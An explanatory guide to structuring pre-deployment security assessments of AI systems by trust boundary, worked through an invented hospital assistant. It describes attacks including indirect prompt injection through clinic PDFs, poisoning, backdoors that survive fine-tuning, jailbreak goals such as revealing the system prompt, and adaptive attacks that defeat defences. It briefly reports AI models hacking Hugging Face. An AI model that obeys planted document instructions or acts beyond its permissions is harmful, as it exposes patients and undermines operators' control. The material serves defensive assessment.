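# Structuring a pre-deployment security assessment of an AI system by trust boundary

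## What is assessed before an AI system goes live

A pre-deployment security assessment is a structured examination of whether an AI system's protections work, based on tests, inspection and interviews. It takes place before real users and real data depend on the system. Governments and standards bodies now ask for these assessments. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires developers to test models, applications and systems as part of a security assessment before releasing them. It also requires the organisation deploying a system to run its own tests first, and recommends using independent testers with relevant technical skills. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a European standard built on the same thirteen principles, followed in December 2025.

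The assessment covers the whole system, because even if the model resists attack, the application around it can show its output to the wrong person. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, an open reference with more than 170 authors, warns that security conclusions about a model do not automatically apply to the software, documents and tools around it.

### The parts of an AI system

The AI model is the trained component that turns an input into a prediction, a text or a proposed action. It consists largely of weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly each feature of the input influences the output. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* explains that training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples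 for a particular task. In Google's example, developers use medical scans to fine-tune a general image-recognition model for X-rays. Because models can memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them later, an assessor counts the training and tuning data as parts of the system even when the training ended months ago.

Other data reach the model only when somebody uses it. A language model's input, called the prompt, usually includes a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions about the model's task, tone and rules. With retrieval, software also fetches stored documents at the time of the request and adds them to the prompt, so a model can work from last night's blood results without retraining.

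Application code assembles the prompt and decides what happens to the output. Tools are the functions through which the system acts on the world, such as sending an email or changing a database. Hosting means the computers, networks and storage on which all of this runs. The list also includes the people who approve outputs and oversee the system. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, uses a shorter list of four elements: environment, platform, model and data. The shorter list suits allocating standard security measures to components. But it has no obvious place for people, or for retrieved documents, because it defines data as what trains or tunes a model. The longer list is more useful for a system that works from incoming documents and relies on a human signature.

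### The hospital assistant

In this invented example, a hospital plans to introduce an assistant that drafts discharge letters, which summarize a hospital stay and the recommended follow-up treatment for the patient and their family doctor. A supplier hosts the language model, and the hospital has had it fine-tuned on 20,000 past letters. The assistant retrieves patient notes and PDFs that outside clinics send, and it can book appointments and message patients.

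It would have three kinds of user. Clinicians ask for drafts, then correct and sign them. Ward clerks arrange follow-up appointments. Patients receive messages and can reply with questions about their appointments.

OWASP advises organisations to record responsibility for each component separately, since one product can mix hosted, self-run and adapted parts. For the hospital that record looks like this:

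| Part | In the invented hospital assistant | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's language model, after fine-tuning | Supplier and hospital share it |
| Tuning data | 20,000 past discharge letters | Hospital |
| Retrieved data | Patient notes; PDFs from outside clinics | Hospital, though the clinics write the PDFs |
| Application code | System prompt, document search, user screens, handling of outputs | Hospital |
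| Tools | Appointment booking, patient messaging | Hospital |
| Hosting | The supplier's servers for the model, the hospital's for the rest | Each for its own |
| People | Clinicians who sign letters; managers who approve and oversee the system | Hospital |

The hospital is responsible for most rows and cannot leave the testing to its supplier, even though it bought the model. Under the UK code, it is a system operator because it deploys the assistant, a data custodian because it controls the records, and a developer because the code's definition of that role includes anyone who adapts a model.

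OWASP divides retrieval systems into five stages and places a distinct trust boundary at each. Suppose a clinician asks for a discharge letter for a patient who has had a hip operation. Before the clinician types anything, the hospital's software has collected the patient's notes and a PDF from the clinic that first examined the hip (ingestion), cut them into short passages and stored those in a searchable index (indexing). When the request arrives, the application checks the clinician's identity, searches the index and fetches the passages that match best (retrieval). It joins the system prompt, the passages and the request into one prompt (augmentation) and sends that to the supplier's servers, where the model drafts the letter (generation).

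A hosted model can only process readable text, so sensitive data exist unencrypted outside the customer's own infrastructure, as OWASP points out. Passages from the hip patient's notes are therefore readable on the supplier's machines while the model works on the draft.

Along with the letter, the model proposes a follow-up appointment in six weeks and a message to tell the patient about it. The application turns these proposals into calls to the booking system and the messaging service. The clinician reads the draft letter, corrects it and signs it.

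### What needs protection, and from whom

The hospital needs to protect patient records, the correctness of the letters, the ability to message patients, and the availability of the service. Security specialists usually group these concerns under confidentiality, integrity and availability. OWASP calls the attacker's matching aims disclose, deceive and disrupt.

Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the records see them. The records are in several places, including the index, the prompts and any logs of those prompts. Kressel and colleagues add the model itself. They argue that if a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the model now contains that information and that someone might extract it with clever questions. By that rule, the hospital should protect its fine-tuned model as carefully as the 20,000 letters.

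Integrity means that letters, records and actions stay as the hospital intends them. A wrong dose of a blood thinner in a discharge letter can injure a patient. A false message sent through the messaging tool would come from the hospital's own number, so patients would have good reason to believe it.

Availability means that the assistant works when the ward needs it. An attacker can harm availability without switching the assistant off, by flooding it with requests that need heavy computation and so slow the service or run up the bill. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists misuse as a further attacker's aim that matters especially for generative AI. Misuse means getting around the owner's restrictions to obtain forbidden outputs.

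NIST also classifies attacks into four kinds by what the attacker controls, which is a practical way to describe who might attack the hospital.

An outsider with no account and no view of the assistant's screen may still be able to send it documents, such as a PDF that looks like a clinic's referral. NIST calls this capability resource control, meaning control over material that the model takes in during use. It matters because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. Text in a document, web page or message that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called indirect prompt injection.

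An ordinary user has an account and can ask the assistant questions, which NIST calls query access. This group includes clinicians, clerks, patients and anyone with a stolen password. A user might try to obtain another patient's notes or the hidden system prompt.

Insiders have access that users lack. A records manager could alter letters before fine-tuning, and an engineer could edit the index or the system prompt. Poisoning means planting or altering data so that a model or a retrieval store later behaves as an attacker wants. Kressel and colleagues repeatedly list insiders among the risks that remain even with good access control, which is designed to let these people in.

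The last kind is a compromised supplier. The supplier may be honest, since a single intruder in its network could take control of the model. Whoever controls the model can change its behaviour for every customer. NIST cites research in which backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a chosen trigger, remained in a pre-trained model after its users had fine-tuned it. The hospital therefore cannot rely on fine-tuning with its own 20,000 letters to remove a backdoor that came with the model.

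An attacker can combine these positions. OWASP describes an intruder who breaks into a development environment, steals a copy of the model, experiments on it in private and then submits the finished attack to the live system as normal input.

### From threat model to residual risk

A threat model describes what needs protection, from whom, and by which routes an attack could come. OWASP asks which threats apply to the system in theory, how they could realistically happen, and what their impact would be. The answers shorten the list of threats to address. In one of OWASP's examples, an organisation worries only about leaks of company data, and its system cannot send data to an outsider. Indirect prompt injection therefore remains a theoretical threat that the organisation does not need to address. The threat stays on the hospital's list because the hospital's assistant takes in documents from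 outside, has access to patient records and can send messages.

After completing the threat model, the assessor examines the controls, which are the technical or organisational measures that should prevent, detect or limit an attack. A filter on incoming PDFs would be one control, and the clinician's signature is another. Some controls are managed by the supplier, not the hospital. For these, OWASP advises turning each control into a requirement on the supplier and verifying the evidence the supplier provides. The assessor can organise the tests by trust boundary, a place where data, commands or authority passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. Four boundaries are enough for an AI system: model, data, application and governance.

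A finding is a weakness that the assessor reports with evidence, a severity and an owner responsible for dealing with it. In the US federal process that Kressel and colleagues build on, assessors write a plan that sets the scope and method, then test, then report. The system's owners repair what they can, the assessors retest the repaired controls, and a dated plan of action covers the remaining weaknesses.

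The risk that remains after all this is residual risk, and somebody has to accept it. AI systems leave more of it than most software does, and under the UK code, developers and operators should expect this despite their controls. NIST gives a technical reason, which is that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no formal security proofs comparable to those that some modern cryptography has under stated conditions. Defenders therefore adopt many measures because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

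### Security, safety and fairness

Security testing deals with harm that an adversary causes. Suppose a discharge letter gives ten times the right dose. This is a security failure if somebody planted the figure in a clinic's PDF. If the model garbled a figure from the notes without anyone interfering, it is an accuracy fault, which clinical safety testing covers. Fairness testing covers whether the letters leave out more follow-up advice for patients of one ethnic group than for others. Kressel and colleagues put fairness, equity, explainability and reliability outside the scope of their framework for this reason, and OWASP likewise makes data and model engineers responsible for a model's correctness when nobody is attacking it.

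Safety and security overlap, and a patient who takes the wrong dose suffers the same injury whether the cause was an accident or an attack. OWASP treats security as one of the things safety depends on, along with sufficient correctness and measures that limit the harm from errors. Many of those measures also help against attacks. A clinician who checks the dose before signing may catch a planted figure as well as an accidental one, and tight limits on what the messaging tool can do reduce the damage from both. Security testers also need the accuracy results, because unless they know how often the assistant makes mistakes when no one is attacking it, they will count some ordinary errors as successful attacks.

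### Why the assessment comes before release

The most familiar argument for early testing is that problems are cheaper to fix before release. At that stage, the hospital can limit the messaging tool's functions by changing some code and a few settings. A year later, the same change could disrupt three wards that have built their routines around the wider version. Problems with training data are even harder to fix. Google warns that using unauthorised data can force an organisation to retrain a model or retire it. Techniques exist for removing one person's records from a trained model, but according to NIST, the exact ones involve retraining from the beginning or from a saved intermediate version. If a batch of letters should not have been in the tuning set, it is better to find out before any ward is waiting for the assistant.

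Testing before the system goes live also keeps the tests from harming patients. Testers can fill the system with fictitious patients and route every message to their own phones, so a failed defence exposes no real person's data. The exception is the fine-tuned model, which in the example has already been trained on letters about real people, so testers have to treat it and its output as confidential.

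A serious finding is also easier to act on before release, because a manager can simply postpone the launch. Once clinicians depend on the assistant to get patients home, switching it off causes problems of its own, and the manager has to weigh those against the finding.

The assessment describes one version of the system at one date. OWASP cautions that evaluation characterises behaviour but does not prove correctness, and that a change to a model, prompt, retrieval source, tool, policy or threshold can invalidate earlier evidence. Kressel and colleagues similarly note that a revised model's effect on the rest of the system may not be obvious at first. If the model is hosted, the supplier can change it while the hospital's own code stays the same. The hospital therefore needs to record the model version, system prompt, document sources and tool settings with every test result, and to test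 again when any of them changes.

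## Trust boundaries and how to draw them for an AI system

A trust boundary needs a check because the two sides deserve different degrees of trust. The idea comes from data-flow diagrams, which software engineers draw to look for weaknesses in a design. A basic diagram shows running programs, data stores, the people and outside services that interact with the system, and arrows for the data that moves between them. For threat modelling, Microsoft's engineers added a dotted line, which Hernan, Lambert and colleagues define in *Threat Modeling* as the border between trusted and untrusted elements. They concede that the line is perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, because trust depends on the purpose, as when most people trust a dentist with their teeth but not with their car.

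Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains that calls crossing a trust boundary often need authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which establishes what the caller may do. The system may also need to validate data that cross the boundary, or block them altogether.

Crispin Cowan, a security engineer, offers a stricter definition in Leviathan Security's *The Calculus of Threat Modeling*. He starts from the security principal, which is any active entity whose access differs from that of something it communicates with. Wherever two principals meet, one can attack the other, and all the places where others can attack a given principal make up its trust boundary. Cowan also gives a rough formula for ranking threats:

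severity ≈ difference in privilege × complexity of the interface

The difference in privilege is the importance of everything the victim can reach and the attacker cannot. In the invented hospital example, the assistant can read the hospital's notes and message its patients, but an outside clinic can do neither. The interface between them is free text interpreted by a language model, which is one of the most complex kinds of interface. A PDF from a clinic therefore ranks near the top of the list, even if it looks harmless.

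Adam Shostack points out in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that engineers use "boundary" for a location, the policy that applies there and the technical system that enforces it. An assessor should record all three, since any of them can be wrong while the others are right. The hospital may have a rule that only the treating team can read a patient's notes, and everyone may agree that the rule applies when the assistant searches the index, yet the search software may contain no permission filter. Shostack partly blames a failure of this general kind for the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks OpenAI had not properly considered how to make its boundaries work.

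Shostack now prefers to drop the word "trust", because some of his students got stuck on its meaning. In an earlier post, *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* (Shostack + Friends Blog), he credits Kim Wuyts with a good argument for keeping it, because "trust" covers privacy, while "security" tends to leave it out. For example, a hospital would want a boundary between patient notes and a supplier's employee who might read them out of curiosity, even though reading them damages no system.

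### Components, layers, assets and perimeters

A trust boundary is easy to confuse with related terms such as "component". A component is a part of the system, such as the search index, and trust boundaries usually lie between components, though not between every pair. Hernan and colleagues advise merging similar elements that use the same technology and sit inside the same boundary, because drawing them separately would add detail without adding a place to check. A boundary can also run through what looks like one component. For example, a computer's memory has a boundary between the parts that belong to ordinary programs and those that belong to the operating system.

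A layer is a level in a stack where each level depends on the one below, as an application depends on a server. Trust can change within a layer. Two apps on the same phone are in the same layer, but Leviathan Security counts them as distinct principals because each has its own identity and access.

An asset is something of value that needs protection. Microsoft lists tangible assets such as medical images, models and training data, and intangible ones such as customer trust. The 20,000 past letters are an asset wherever they are stored. They cross a boundary when the hospital hands them over for fine-tuning.

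A network perimeter, which separates an organisation's own network from the internet, is one of many trust boundaries, and it can be misleading for an AI system. No Starch Press' *AI Threats* shows a typical diagram with three zones: the user's browser has low trust, the interface that receives requests has medium trust, and the databases and model behind it have high trust, so that engineers can reasonably assume the data there are accurate. That assumption would fail in the hospital, because a clinic's PDF enters the network legitimately and the hospital's own software stores it in the index. The text still comes from an outsider and is no more reliable in the index than it was in the email.

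### Drawing the boundaries

An assessor can draw the boundaries in four steps, preferably at a whiteboard with the people who built the system.

The first step is to list the flows and record what moves along each arrow and how it travels. Hernan and colleagues give rules of thumb for finding the arrows that people forget. Data do not appear from nowhere or vanish, so every store needs a writer and a reader. In their worked example, a sales database received data that nobody ever read, and the designer was tempted to call the reader out of scope. Applying this rule to the hospital means asking who reads the logs that contain full prompts. Data also cannot move directly from a person to a disk, so there must always be a program between them. Cowan's technique for finding missing arrows is to ask the engineers whether the diagram is complete, chat about baseball for a while, and ask again.

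The next step is to mark who controls each end. Control means being able to decide what is sent or change what arrives, and it may differ from ownership. The hospital owns its copy of a clinic's PDF, but the clinic decided its contents. Hernan and colleagues recommend treating everything on the far side of a boundary as an outside party that can do anything, because an attacker doesn't have to use the software the designers intended. A patient's reply might therefore come from anyone holding the patient's phone.

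The next step is to identify what is assumed about the receiver's input and write it as a statement that could be false. Microsoft's examples from ordinary software include the assumptions that cloud services are trustworthy and that all logged-in users mean well. For a clinic's PDF, the statement might be "This text contains only medical facts."

Finally, the assessor names a check that would catch that particular belief if it were false. For example, a virus scanner looks for malicious code in a PDF, but it does not test whether the text contains an instruction to the model, and the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data by itself. If nobody can name a suitable check, the assessor can record that as a finding before running any tests.

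The table applies the steps to the main flows in the hospital assistant. The last column assigns each flow to one of the four boundaries.

| Flow | Who controls each end | What the receiver believes | Check to look for | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past letters to fine-tuning | Hospital records staff; supplier | The letters are genuine, correct and cleared for this use | Review of the selection; proof that nobody altered it afterwards | Data |
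| Clinic's PDF to search index | Outside clinic, or someone posing as it; hospital | A known clinic sent it, and it contains only medical facts | Sender verification; screening for instructions; a label showing its origin | Data |
| Retrieved passages to prompt | Hospital index; application acting for one clinician | The passages concern this patient, and this clinician may read them | Permission filter at the time of the search | Data |
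| Prompt to hosted model | Hospital; supplier | The supplier uses the text only to produce the answer | Encrypted connection; contract terms and evidence on storage | Model |
| New model version to live service | Supplier; hospital | The new version behaves like the tested one | Fixed version number; repeat tests before a change | Model |
| Draft letter to patient record | Model; clinician | The doses and advice match the notes | Clinician's comparison with the notes before signing | Application |
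| Proposed booking or message to tool | Model; hospital's booking and messaging systems | The clinician's request called for this action | Limits on recipients and actions; confirmation by the clinician | Application |
| Patient's reply to assistant | Whoever holds the phone; hospital | The patient wrote it | Identity check; no access to other patients' records | Application |
| Security report to hospital manager | Supplier; hospital | The report covers the service that the hospital bought | Comparison of scope, date and version | Governance |
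| Approval to go live | Manager; engineers | The manager has the authority and has seen the findings | Named, dated decision with the findings attached | Governance |

With the boundaries in place, the assessor can go through the threats at each crossing. Microsoft's usual list is STRIDE, which stands for spoofing (a false identity), tampering, repudiation (doing something and then denying it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Hernan and colleagues check running programs for all six; data flows and stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service; and outside parties for spoofing and repudiation. If hidden text in a clinic's PDF makes the assistant message a patient, the person who hid it has gained an ability they had no right to, which is elevation of privilege. Microsoft recommends the list for beginners who might otherwise overlook a category,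 but warns that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch.

Whether to examine data flows that never cross a trust boundary is disputed. One rule of thumb in Microsoft's guidance is not to care about data that have not crossed one. Hernan and colleagues consider a flow from a program to a database inside the same boundary. A theorist would ignore it because the designer has already decided to trust both ends, whereas a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They recommend giving the exposed flow more effort without ignoring the internal one. Their best reason is that the diagram may be wrong. If the database turns out to be on another machine, the supposedly internal flow is about as exposed as the external one. The hospital would face the same problem if its engineers drew the search index inside the hospital's boundary and later discovered that another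 company hosts it.

### How published schemes divide an AI system

Several organisations have divided AI systems into parts for security work, in different ways. Kressel and colleagues' SAFE-AI framework divides a system into environment, platform, model and data. The environment covers infrastructure, networks, computing power and storage, and the platform covers application software, AI software and the operating system. Every risk must be addressed in at least one of the four elements.

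OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, which reached version 1 in November 2025, groups its tests into four categories. Its public repository lists 14 tests for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data, a total of 32, although some sources give 44.

*SAIF risk map components*, part of Google's framework for secure AI, uses the same four headings but assigns components to them differently. Its data components all concern training: the original sources, the filtering and processing, and the finished training set. Infrastructure includes model tuning, storage, and the systems that serve the model to users.

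*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three kinds of audit. Governance audits examine the companies that design and distribute language models, model audits examine a model after its initial training but before release, and application audits examine the products built on it. The results of each audit inform the others. The audits cover ethical and legal questions as well as security, and none is devoted to data.

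The differences matter when somebody divides the work between teams. The table shows where parts of the hospital assistant would end up.

| Item | Kressel and colleagues | OWASP | Google | Four trust boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past letters for tuning | Data | Infrastructure, for the test of poisoned fine-tuning | Data; the tuning process is infrastructure | Data |
| Retrieved clinic PDFs | No obvious place | Application, for the test of indirect prompt injection | Application, if an agent fetches them | Data on entry; application when they influence an action |
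| Filter on the model's input | Platform, as application software | Application, for the test of prompt injection | Model | Application |
| Booking and messaging tools | Platform | Application and infrastructure | Application | Application |
| Servers and networks | Environment | Infrastructure | Infrastructure | No boundary of their own |
| Manager's approval | No obvious place | No test | No component | Governance |

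OWASP's headings can mislead a team that assigns tests by title. The data section covers training-data exposure, leaks during use, diversity of the data, harmful content, and consent. The test for poisoned training sets is in the model section, and the test for poisoned fine-tuning is in the infrastructure section. A team that ran only the "data" tests on the 20,000 letters would therefore never check whether somebody had tampered with them.

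SAFE-AI's definition of data leaves out the clinic's PDFs, although the framework elsewhere lists unvetted changes to "training and operational data" as a threat. An assessor can close this gap by treating retrieved documents as data. Following the definition literally could exclude the material that an outsider can most easily influence.

Each of these schemes is reasonable for its own purpose. Google's map describes how developers build AI, so much of it covers training. SAFE-AI helps organisations assign existing protections to parts of a system. An assessor who wants to know where an attacker can get in needs a scheme organised by trust boundary crossings.

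### The SAFE-AI matrix

Kressel and colleagues' main tool is a large matrix. Each row is a threat, and four of the columns are the system elements. The cells in those columns list controls from the NIST catalogue that US federal agencies use. Other columns explain the concern in prose, describe the residual risk and refer to a related technique in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

The row for "loss of models" concerns an attacker who destroys or corrupts a model. The explanation mentions unpatched software, weak access control and poor protection of assets, and identifies write access as the most important thing to restrict. The row lists four controls for the environment, five for the platform, nine for the model and one for data. Only AC-6, least privilege, appears in all four cells. It limits people and programs to the access their work requires.

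That control means something different in each cell. For the environment, it could mean that only two administrators can reach the server that stores the model, and for data, that a ward clerk cannot edit the tuning letters. Kressel and colleagues consider such repetition normal and attach separate interview questions to each element. The residual-risk column lists insiders again, along with the risk that corruption could go unnoticed.

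The framework marks 100 existing controls in the NIST catalogue as potentially affected by AI. An assessor should reconsider these controls when a system contains AI. NIST had not published a version of the catalogue for AI systems when Kressel and colleagues wrote. Reusing the existing controls lets assessment teams keep most of their familiar process. When another company hosts the model, most of the controls become hybrid, meaning the supplier carries out one part and the customer another. The two must agree on exactly who does what. In the hospital's case, the supplier would restrict access to the stored model, and the hospital would restrict access to the account that can replace or delete it.

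The number of controls in a row is a poor guide to the size of the threat. The row for model poisoning contains a single control, on the supply chain, but its explanation describes the potential attack surface as very large. The explanation also recommends access control, continuous testing and baselines for normal performance, most of which an assessor would miss by reading only the cells.

The matrix also doesn't show how data moves between elements. A clinic's PDF passes through the environment and the platform on its way to the model, and each element might have all its listed controls while nobody checks the PDF for instructions that the model might follow. The matrix works better as a checklist for each boundary once the assessor has drawn the data flows.

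### Where infrastructure goes

The three schemes that describe a system's parts all have a heading for infrastructure, but the four trust boundaries do not. This is because a server can carry several kinds of flow, and the trust decision depends on what it carries. The servers still need testing. The machine that stores the search index belongs to the data boundary, because anyone who can write to it can change what the assistant reads. The server that runs the booking software belongs to the application boundary. The supplier's machines belong to the model boundary, although the hospital can rarely inspect them directly. Google similarly notes that the risks of storing and serving a model apply to organisations that do so themselves, while many others use a remote model.

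Under this arrangement, an administrator's account that can access every server crosses all the boundaries, so each team may assume that another has tested it. The same can happen with a flood of requests that exhausts the system's computing power, which OWASP treats as an infrastructure test. The assessor should list these shared items separately and assign each one an owner. If the hospital ran the model on its own machines, there would be so many shared items that a fifth heading might be worthwhile.

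A component can sit on two boundaries, and important components usually do. The hospital's search index receives documents from clinics and supplies passages to the application. The fine-tuned model is exposed to whoever prepared the letters and to the supplier that hosts it. Cowan's definition allows this, because a principal can meet any number of others. It is therefore more practical to assign flows, rather than components, to boundaries. Each flow then belongs to one boundary, and a component can appear once for each of its flows. Some work will overlap, which Hernan and colleagues welcome because another reviewer may notice a threat that the first one misses.

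### Whether governance is a trust boundary

Governance is the hardest case. The argument against calling it a trust boundary starts with the diagram, where a boundary is a dotted line across an arrow that represents data in motion. When a manager signs an approval, no data need pass from a less trusted program to a more trusted one, and a tester has no input to send. Mökander and colleagues treat governance as a level of audit, with its own subject and methods. On this view, governance is a level above the other boundaries and determines what checks they should have. Also, if every occasion on which one person relies on another is a trust boundary, a hospital has millions of them, and the term no longer helps anyone decide where to look.

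The argument for treating relationships with suppliers and managers as trust boundaries is that claims and authority cross them, and an attacker can falsify both. A supplier claims that it has tested its model, keeps no prompts and will announce changes, and the hospital acts on those claims without seeing the supplier's systems. Authority crosses when an engineer changes the system prompt because a message seems to come from the manager in charge. Older usage is partly compatible with this view. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* includes connections to third-party services and administrator-only parts of a system among its examples. The threat categories in *AI Threats* include one for "operators and governance", alongside data and model attacks.

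The four drawing steps can help decide which parts of governance are trust boundaries and which belong to the layer above. A supplier's security report passes between a sender and a receiver under different control, the receiver believes something when it arrives, and somebody can check that belief. The report therefore crosses a trust boundary as defined above, even if it arrives on paper. A policy that clinicians must attend annual training involves no such crossing, so it belongs to the layer above. An assessor can test the boundary part of governance much like the other boundaries, by asking what would happen if the claim or the approval were false.

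Keeping governance among the four also gives the supplier's claims a place in the plan. Otherwise, the teams testing the model and the data may each take those claims as given. The drawback is that evidence about governance comes from documents and interviews, which can show that an approval process exists but do not produce an attack success rate (the share of repeated attempts in which an attack achieves its goal).

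### Starting from assets instead

A rival method starts from the things worth protecting. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) argue that existing frameworks make defenders work out how each step of an attack would apply to their product, and so analyse the product again for every new attack. With their method, defenders analyse the product once and compare each new attack with the result.

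Defenders first list the AI assets, including datasets, the model, prompts, outputs and any documents for retrieval. For each asset, they record the abilities an attacker could gain, such as reading it or writing to it. Another ability, peculiar to AI, is contributing, which means adding new data without being able to see or alter the rest. The complete list of assets and abilities is the adversary's footprint. Defenders then describe each known attack by the abilities it requires. An attack is in scope if the abilities in the footprint satisfy all its requirements. Otherwise, it is out of scope, and the defenders write down why.

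To use a backdoor, for instance, an attacker must be able to plant a trigger in the training data and later put that trigger into the model's input. Suppose the hospital's clinicians often copied paragraphs from clinics' PDFs into their discharge letters. A clinic could then have contributed text to the tuning data years ago without any access to the hospital's systems, and it can still send PDFs today. At the data boundary, an assessor might rate a few copied paragraphs as minor. The asset-centric method lists the two abilities together, so the assessor can see that one outsider has both.

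The method also catches assets that the arrows on the diagram would not reveal. For example, the model's answers can leak details of the old letters to the user, even though the diagram shows no flow between them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that test results reveal a model's blind spots and can guide an attacker, so the hospital's own assessment report also needs protection.

Under this method, defenders list the abilities an attacker might already have gained over components from outside, and justify any limits they assume on those abilities. They can base this justification on records of a model's origin, the producer's reputation, or wide use and study by researchers. Reputation is the weakest of these, because even an honest supplier may have an intruder in its network.

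The evidence for the asset-centric method is still thin. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues applied it to one retrieval system for businesses. They judged the document store well protected but thought clever prompts might bypass the filter around the language model, so they could concentrate on the filter. They did not compare the result with a boundary-based analysis of the same system, so the case shows that the method can be used but not that it finds more weaknesses. The method also depends on a good list of assets. The hospital's ability to message patients under its own name is easier to miss when listing datasets and models than when looking at a diagram with an arrow from the model to the messaging tool.

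The two methods can be used together, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues present theirs as a complement to existing frameworks. Their method also uses boundaries for outside components, with defenders stating their assumptions where an asset passes from one system to another. For the hospital, a sensible order is to draw the flows, assign them to the four boundaries, and then ask, for each main asset, what a single attacker could do by combining abilities gained at different boundaries.

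## Assessing the model

The hospital in the invented example assumes that the language model answering its requests is the one it chose and tested, that the model stays within its limits when someone sends it hostile input, and that the model's answers do not reveal the letters in its training data. Each of these assumptions needs its own tests. Testers send most of their inputs straight to the model, without the application's filters, so that they know which part failed.

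### What testers can learn at each level of access

The available tests depend on how much of the model the testers can reach.

| Access | What testers can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Check the model's files; read the exact probability the model gives to any text; search for hostile inputs with the model's internal calculations; run unlimited trials | Proof that no hidden behaviour exists |
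| Fine-tuning access | Choose the training examples; compare the model before and after; plant fictitious records and look for them later | The files and training data of the supplier's original model |
| Hosted interface | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with probabilities | The files; the supplier's own filters; certainty about which version answered |

The hospital's testers have only the hosted interface, but they can still prove that a weakness exists, for example by getting the model to reveal a patient's address. Finding no leak is less conclusive, because they can only wait for an address to appear, whereas a tester with the weights could calculate how likely the model is to produce one. The hospital's testers also have less access than an intruder in the supplier's network would have, so they cannot rehearse that intruder's attack and have to ask the supplier for evidence.

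### Checking that it is the right model

Provenance is the record of who made a model and from what, and integrity means that nobody has altered it since. Testers who have the files can check integrity with a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single byte produces a different hash, so the testers calculate the hash themselves and compare it with the publisher's value. The comparison only helps if the publisher's value arrives by a separate route, because an intruder who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the hash beside it. A digital signature reduces this problem because the publisher signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Neither check detects a backdoor that an intruder planted before the publisher signed the files.

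Some file formats for saving models, such as the widely used pickle, can contain code that runs as soon as somebody loads the file. An attacker could use this to take over the computer before anyone runs the model. Formats such as safetensors store the weights without executable code.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turns these checks into evidence that software can verify. The team, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, began with an ingredients list for AI models. When they tried it on a working platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, many of its questions required information that was unpublished or impossible to verify. They replaced the list with the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which has 41 fields for the results of automated scans. The compulsory fields include a hash for every file and a loading policy that blocks unsafe formats.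 In a trial with a compressed copy of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the team added one file in an unsafe format and another with a single altered byte. The software blocked both and recorded the outcomes as signed evidence.

AIRS also includes tests of the model's behaviour, which are much less dependable. One test checks for contaminated training data using the probabilities the model assigns to text. In a trial with 30 samples, it had an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such tests to decide where to look more closely, but not to accept a model.

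The hospital never receives the files, so it cannot run the file checks itself, but it can ask the supplier for the hashes, signature and scan results for the exact version it uses. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the supplier attaches to a shared original model. If so, the hospital should also ask for the adapter's hash, since a supplier with many customers could attach the wrong one.

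The hospital can also test the model from outside by sending it the same set of prompts every week and comparing the answers. A marked change suggests the supplier has altered something. Steady answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a backdoor that reacts only to its trigger would not affect them.

### Resistance to hostile input

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its restrictions forbid. Before trying any, the testers write down what an attacker would want, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether an attempt succeeded. For the hospital, one goal might be "the model reveals a sentence of the system prompt", and another "the draft recommends a drug that the user named but the notes rule out". The testers then try to reach each goal in various ways, such as rewording the request, disguising its purpose or building up to it gradually.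 They test the fine-tuned version because the supplier's results for the original model may no longer apply.

The assessment needs to test conversations as well as single messages. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), fixed single-message tests substantially overestimate robustness, because a model that behaves well in a single exchange often stops doing so in a longer one.

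Defences also tend to do badly against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, most with a success rate above 90%, although the original evaluations of most had reported rates near zero. Newer work suggests some improvement but no solution. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that many defences that stop fixed attacks protect much less against adaptive ones. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), extra training cut human attackers' success rate from 36.2% to 11.7%.

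### Counting repeated attempts

A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same input can produce different outputs. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model resists an attack, so testers repeat each attack and report the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts.

Suppose an attack fails 100 times out of 100. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, testers solve

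(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.03. If the true rate were 3% or more, 100 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3% is the 95% upper bound. A handy approximation for n straight failures is 3/n. Bringing the bound down to 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 failures in a row.

Low rates matter because attackers can repeat their attempts too. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

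1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The testers could easily miss such a weakness, since 100 trials would all fail about 37% of the time.

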